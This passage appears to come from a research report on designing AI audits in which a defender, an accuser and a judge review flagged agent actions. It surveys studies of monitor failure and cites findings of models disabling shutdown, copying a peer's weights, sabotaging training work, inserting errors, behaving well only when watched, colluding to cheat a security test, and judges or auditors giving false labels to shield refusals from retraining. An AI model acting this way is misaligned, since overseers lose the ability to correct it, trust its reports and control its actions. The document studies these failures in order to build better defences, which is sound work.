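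Both benign models showed more misbehavior than Anthropic's released models, and one gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The auditor looked for further clear examples of sabotage, found none, and did not accuse either model. In a real audit, someone would have followed up on these warning signs. A defender might then have helped establish whether the false report was a mistake.

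The result is weak evidence about the false-alarm rate because the test included only two benign models. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The automated auditor on its own found only one of the three saboteurs, so the human was needed in this test mainly to catch the saboteurs it missed.

### Findings from control evaluations

Critics of a defense worry about cases where the agent really has done something harmful, and control evaluations come closest to these cases. In a small 2025 test by Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes, hearing from the model that wrote the code cut false alarms from 28 to 14 of 39, but also cut the number of harmful cases caught from 24 to 14 of 34. *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control* (Pramod, Khoriaty and colleagues, 2026) found that questioning an agent improved safety, but most of the gain came from the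 monitor stating a specific concern, and the agent's answer added no measurable benefit. *Enhancing Monitoring in AI Control through Trusted Debate* proposes having trusted models argue both sides, so the model that wrote the code takes no part in the debate.

If stating the concern is the useful step, an audit can get most of the benefit without hearing from the investigated agent. The accuser would write down exactly what might be wrong, and the judge would check the record for it. A separate defender could still answer the charge with documents.

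### Counting the harmful actions among the cleared ones

A lenient process clears many more cases than it upholds, so even a small share of mistakes among the cleared cases can mean a high miss rate. The table shows the share of all real cases that two of the processes above would have missed, assuming everything they upheld was real.

| Process | Cleared | Upheld | Real cases lost if 1% of the cleared were real | If 5% were real |
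|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal's reviewers | 135 | 36 | 4% | 16% |
| FrogNano's reviewer | 515 | 31 | 14% | 45% |

A company could look for these mistakes by rechecking a random sample of cleared actions, but in the worked example this would usually fail. The defense clears about 4,505 actions, of which 9 (0.2%) are harmful, so a sample of 100 would contain no harmful action 82% of the time. Even if the judge had cleared all 90 harmful actions, the sample would contain none about 14% of the time.

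A company can get a better estimate by planting harmful actions. If its monitor flags 300 of them and the judge clears 30, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 14%. If the judge also clears 90% of false flags, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 360 to 710. On that evidence, a company that considers a miss as bad as 200 false alarms could go ahead with the defense, and one that considers it as bad as 5,000 could rule it out. A company that considers it as bad as 500 would need a larger test.

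Planted actions may also be easier to recognize than real ones, which would make the defense look safer than it is. The company could include harmful actions from past incidents and calculate their miss rate separately. It should also report the miss rate by severity, since a judge who clears 10% of harmful actions overall might clear 2% of the obvious deletions and 30% of the subtle flaws. At the monitor's 1.8% precision, the break-even ratio would then be about 2,500 for the deletions and 167 for the flaws.

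## Whether the defender would side with the investigated agent

Planting harmful actions in an audit can show how many of them a defense clears, but not why. Because a defender's job is to argue for the investigated agent, a lenient brief is not a sign of a problem by itself. The problem is a defender that finds a message withdrawing the agent's permission and leaves it out, or an accuser that sees the harm and drops the charge.

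### Collusion, leniency and shared mistakes

Suppose an agent did something harmful, the defender called it benign and the judge agreed. The defender may have colluded with the agent to hide the harm. It may have been lenient because it is the same model as the agent. Or it may have made the same mistake as the judge, because similar models tend to misread the same evidence.

Agents can collude without an agreement. Each can bend a rule because it expects the other to do the same, or one can shield another that never asked for help. Agents also sometimes organize themselves. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents helped each other cheat on a security test over a week in July 2026.

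*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a paper on pricing agents, defines collusion by how the agents would react to a change rather than by the outcome. An audit can test the defender in the same way. The company changes one circumstance, keeps the evidence the same, and checks whether the defender's brief changes.

| Cause | Error it produces | Change that should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate collusion | Misses | Reverse what the verdict will lead to |
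| Leniency toward own work | Misses, mostly on bad work | Show the action in a fresh context |
| Shared mistake | Misses and false alarms | Use a model with different weaknesses, or supply the missing fact |

An honest defense should depend only on the evidence. If the company removes an authorization from the record, an honest defender stops citing it. If the company changes only who took the action, or what will happen to that agent, the defense should stay the same. A defender that colludes with the agent may behave honestly when it suspects a test, so an unchanged defense is only weak evidence of honesty.

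The company can also compare the defender's searches with its brief to see whether it left out unfavorable records it found. This works only if the rules require the defender to report such records, because otherwise omitting them is ordinary advocacy. A defender could still avoid searching where it expects bad news, which would be hard to tell from a lack of thoroughness. Messages between the agents are not enough to show that the defender acted on the other agent's behalf either. *Colosseum* (2026) describes attempted collusion, in which agents plan to collude but their actions show almost no trace of it.

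### Leniency toward one's own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge an action more favorably when it appears to be their own. In one task, a model wrote a patch for a real software issue and rated its correctness, and the project's tests showed whether the patch worked. In another, planted comments led the model to write insecure code, and the model then rated the risk or decided whether to approve the patch. Other tasks involved phishing emails and leaks of confidential documents.

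The model rated each action in one of three settings: in a fresh conversation where the action appeared in the user's message, in the same response that produced the action, or in the next turn, when the user asked for a rating. The action stayed the same, so any difference in ratings had to come from the setting.

Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the rating came one turn later and 0.89 in the same response. Models therefore ranked about 11 pairs in 100 in the wrong order when rating their work in the same response, compared with 1 in 100 in a fresh conversation. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for broken patches.

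In one of the security settings, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own earlier work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and at 0 after apparently committing the leak itself. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently help.

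Tests on other models' outputs would usually miss this. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches that GPT-5 had written, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the settings that made the patches look like its own. A developer who tested a monitor this way would expect an AUROC of about 0.99 and set the threshold accordingly, but would get about 0.89 once the model monitored its own work. One exception was the phishing tasks, where ratings shifted even though the model had not produced any of the actions.

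An agent that defends itself in the session where it acted is in the situation that produced the bias. A copy of the same model that reads the log in a fresh conversation mostly avoids the bias, even if the prompt says the action was its own. Such statements typically moved the average rating by less than half a point. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found that putting an evaluator's own name on a security plan changed the plan's score by 0.0 on average. Rereading one's own work doesn't always lead to leniency. In the alert-sorting tests, Self-Refine's reviews mostly created false alarms.

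These tasks were short and simple, so the size of the bias in a long agent session is unknown. But the results show that something resembling collusion can occur without any intent to deceive. As Khullar and colleagues point out, a company that catches its monitor excusing a bad action can't conclude that the monitor is scheming.

### Similar models, similar mistakes

A fresh context doesn't help if the defender and the judge would misread the evidence anyway. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

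| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace after accounting for other factors. More accurate models also agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for an audit, because a company that picks the best available models for each role is also picking models whose mistakes overlap.

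A judge can seem to favor a model, perhaps without any loyalty to it, because it would make the same mistakes and so marks those wrong answers as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models with similar mistakes, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a small Qwen model to be right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. A shared model family doesn't always produce this effect. In a control test in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a judge from the writer's own family gained nothing from reading that family's text.

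Adding more model families helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.391. With k judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which for nine judges is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of those items may simply be ambiguous, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, adds that correlations between pairs understate how often a whole group fails together.

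Suppose an accuser and a judge each misread 10% of harmful actions, and a harmful action slips through when both do. If their errors were independent, this would happen to 1% of harmful actions. With Kohli's correlation it happens to

0.1² + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 4.5%.

The audit would miss about four of the 90 harmful actions that the monitor flagged in the first worked example, instead of one. Shared mistakes also cause false alarms, because a defender can't point out an innocent explanation that it and the monitor both overlooked for the same reason.

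### Models that shield other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models knowingly protect one another. A model had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a model. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompts contained no instruction to protect the other model, only a description of the two models' past dealings. All eight models tested sometimes protected their peer. They slipped errors into their work, disabled the shutdown mechanism, behaved well only when they thought someone was watching, or copied the weights to another server.

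*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the peer had been a good collaborator, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. A defender wouldn't normally control a server, so the closer parallel is grading, where models raised a failing peer's score above the shutdown threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeals process. An open refusal is much less of a problem for an audit, because the company can see it and assign another model.

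*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same overall pattern, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When it replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, the models protected the human about as much as the AI. This suggests that they are reluctant to cause a severe outcome for someone they have worked with, rather than loyal to other AIs. If so, a company could reduce the risk by using a defender that has no history with the investigated agent and not telling the defender the consequences of a guilty verdict.

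In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to an audit. A judge read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help run a surveillance system. The judge only had to state whether the model had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant." According to the prompt, developers would use transcripts with this label to train the refusal out of future models. Each judge made 90 calls across 18 transcripts.

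| Judge | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% |

Lynch and colleagues then reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would train the refusal away. The transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, but Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% and Mythos Preview's from 85.6% to 16.7%. Misreading alone can't explain drops this large. In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledged the refusal and then chose the wrong label because of what the correct one would do.

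A stricter definition of compliance cut the Claude judges' error rates to between 7% and 23%, mostly because several then declined to give a label. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls.

The gap between Claude and the other models is hard to interpret because Lynch and colleagues picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. The judges were also protecting conduct that many people would defend, which is different from covering for an agent that stole data. An audit is most at risk when an agent misbehaves for reasons its auditors share. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training run and secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 trials. A defender with the same objection might well describe the sabotage as a technical fault.

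### When the accuser gives way

A colluding accuser can do more damage than a colluding defender, because if the accuser drops a valid charge, nobody else in the audit has the job of proving harm. If a defender hides a document, the accuser may still find it.

Lynch and colleagues observed something close to this in an auditing agent that tested a model over a long conversation, wrote a report, and then labeled the model compliant or non-compliant. The auditor knew that a non-compliant label would lead to retraining that removed the model's refusal. As the auditor, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, the auditors gave no wrong labels in 30 runs.

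In one of the Opus 4.6 runs, the report accurately stated that the model canceled an experiment and refused to restart it, but labeled the model compliant. A judge who read only the label would have missed the refusal. An audit should therefore pass the accuser's findings to the judge even when the accuser recommends clearing the action.

An accuser can also drop a charge without colluding, either because the defender has a good answer or because the accuser loses an argument it should have won, as in Jiang and colleagues' agreement traps. The company can distinguish these cases by checking what changed before the accuser dropped the charge. A new document is a good reason to drop it. Collusion is more likely if the accuser drops the charge without new evidence but keeps it when the verdict has no consequences for the agent.

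If the accuser concedes even occasionally, the judge clears many more harmful actions. Suppose the judge clears 10% of the 90 harmful actions when the accuser argues against them and 70% when it concedes. The 70% is the share of wrong answers that Claude Opus 4.5 endorsed after hearing only a defense. If the accuser concedes in a fifth of the cases, the judge clears about 20 harmful actions (7.2 + 12.6) instead of 9.

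### What rewards and penalties can deter

The usual argument against collusion, that the two sides have opposed rewards, applies only to the accuser. An accuser that earns a reward for each harmful action it exposes loses that reward by keeping quiet. But a defender rewarded for each clearance gains even when the clearance is false, which gives it a reason to collude with the investigated agent.

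Opposed rewards also work only if the accuser cares about its reward more than about any aim it shares with the investigated agent. Let R be the value to the accuser of the reward it gives up and S the value of the shared aim. Its gain from a false clearance is g = S − R. If R is larger than S, the accuser has no reason to collude. Otherwise the company has to add a penalty P, which the accuser pays if a later check exposes it. If the company checks a share q of the cleared actions, and each check is reliable, collusion doesn't pay when

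qP > g.

If R = 1 and S = 5, then g = 4, and the penalty must be more than 80 when 5% of cases are checked. Raising the reward R to 4.5 lowers g to 0.5, so the penalty only has to be more than 10. The same inequality applies to the defender, except that the defender's reward increases g instead of reducing it.

The next table applies the formula to the first worked example, in which the defense clears about 4,505 actions. The last column covers the case where a human reviewer recognizes only half of the false clearances, which doubles the necessary penalty.

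| Share checked | Files for human reviewers | Penalty must exceed | If reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 100g | 200g |
| 5% | 225 | 20g | 40g |
| 20% | 901 | 5g | 10g |

The formula suits agents that learn from a numerical reward. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation in which simple learning programs set prices. Collusion fell to almost nothing as the penalty rose. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with language models that ran competing firms. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules and 5.6% of runs with enforced sanctions, while a written ban alone made no reliable difference.

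Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found that agents that check each other's work responded less to penalties. A rule allowed two agents to accept each other's code only after reading the complete log, but the channel between them was too small to carry one. The agents earned points for correct verdicts, so accepting the work anyway usually earned them points. Once both had started doing so, Cahyono deducted 10 points each time an agent broke the rule.

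| Model | Both accept, no change | With the penalty | With the penalty and a message naming the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The penalty alone had no significant effect, but it is a weak test of the inequality because 10 points only canceled the reward for accepting sound work. It is more telling that the pairs kept accepting in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes after a notice that the rewards had stopped. The agents were also bending a rule they could not follow rather than hiding harm. When Cahyono made the complete logs available, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of planted faulty work.

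In several situations, the formula doesn't apply to a model at all. A threat can't deter leniency toward one's own work or shared mistakes, because the model doesn't choose them, though training on the right answers might reduce them. A deployed model that no longer learns loses nothing when its score drops, unless its earlier training made it care about scores. If a model can tell which cases humans will check, q is zero in the rest. Idowu and colleagues add that developers can easily copy or modify an agent, so it may be unclear which model should bear the penalty. If a single false clearance could be catastrophic, catching the defender afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm.

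To learn from penalties, the defender would also need examples of misbehavior. Random checks of cleared files would often find none, so a developer would have to plant most of them.

### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is probably to have the defender read the log in a new conversation, which avoids most of the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. The company then has to pay for the model to process the log again, and the defender doesn't know anything the agent knew but didn't record. The defender can still send written questions to the agent and check the answers against the records.

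The defender should also start each case without memory of earlier ones. When Cahyono wiped both agents' memories, collusion ended in every pair, but when only part of the memory was removed, it continued in 8 of 9 combinations of model and memory type. Without memory, a defender has to rediscover in every case that a nightly job restores the folder. The company could avoid this by keeping such facts in a reference file that a person has checked and that contains no record of past arguments or verdicts.

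A defender from another model family is less likely to share the investigated agent's values, and Agarwal used reviewers from another family to check reports of software flaws. But Kohli's results suggest that such a defender would still make many of the same mistakes. Using a different model also doesn't reliably end collusion. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a new one from another family and kept the reward in place, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Using a defender from another family may also require the company to show its confidential logs to a second AI developer.

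A third option is a weaker defender that the company trusts because it seems incapable of planning a deception or has a long record of good behavior. It would find fewer innocent explanations and make more mistakes, though Kim, Garg and colleagues' results suggest that its mistakes would overlap less with those of the strongest models. A weaker defender may still side with the investigated agent. In the replication of the peer-preservation study, the smaller Qwen3.5 models tended to protect their peers more than the larger ones did.

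Random human audits don't depend on any model's values, but they take a lot of time. At an hour per file, checking 5% of the cleared actions in the worked example would take 225 hours. The reviewers also have to be good at spotting harmful actions. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, and at that rate a 5% audit would need a penalty of about 147 times the gain. Reviewers who investigate one file at a time should do much better, but a company can't assume that they catch everything.

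Of these remedies, only planted cases with known answers can also show which problem the company has. The company could select 140 cases of harmful AI behavior, place a record in each file that proves the harm, and count how often the defender finds the record but doesn't report it. It would then repeat the test with the consequence of the verdict reversed. With 140 cases in each condition, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in concealment from 5% to 15%. It could run the same comparison with the accuser and count how often the accuser drops a charge.

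The planted cases have to match how the company will use the defender. If the investigated agent defends itself, the cases must be actions that the same model took in the same session, since tests on another model's actions could miss its leniency toward itself. Producing such cases takes a lot of work, because someone has to get the model to misbehave first. The cases also have to be hard to recognize as tests, because a defender that behaves well only when watched would pass every test it recognized.
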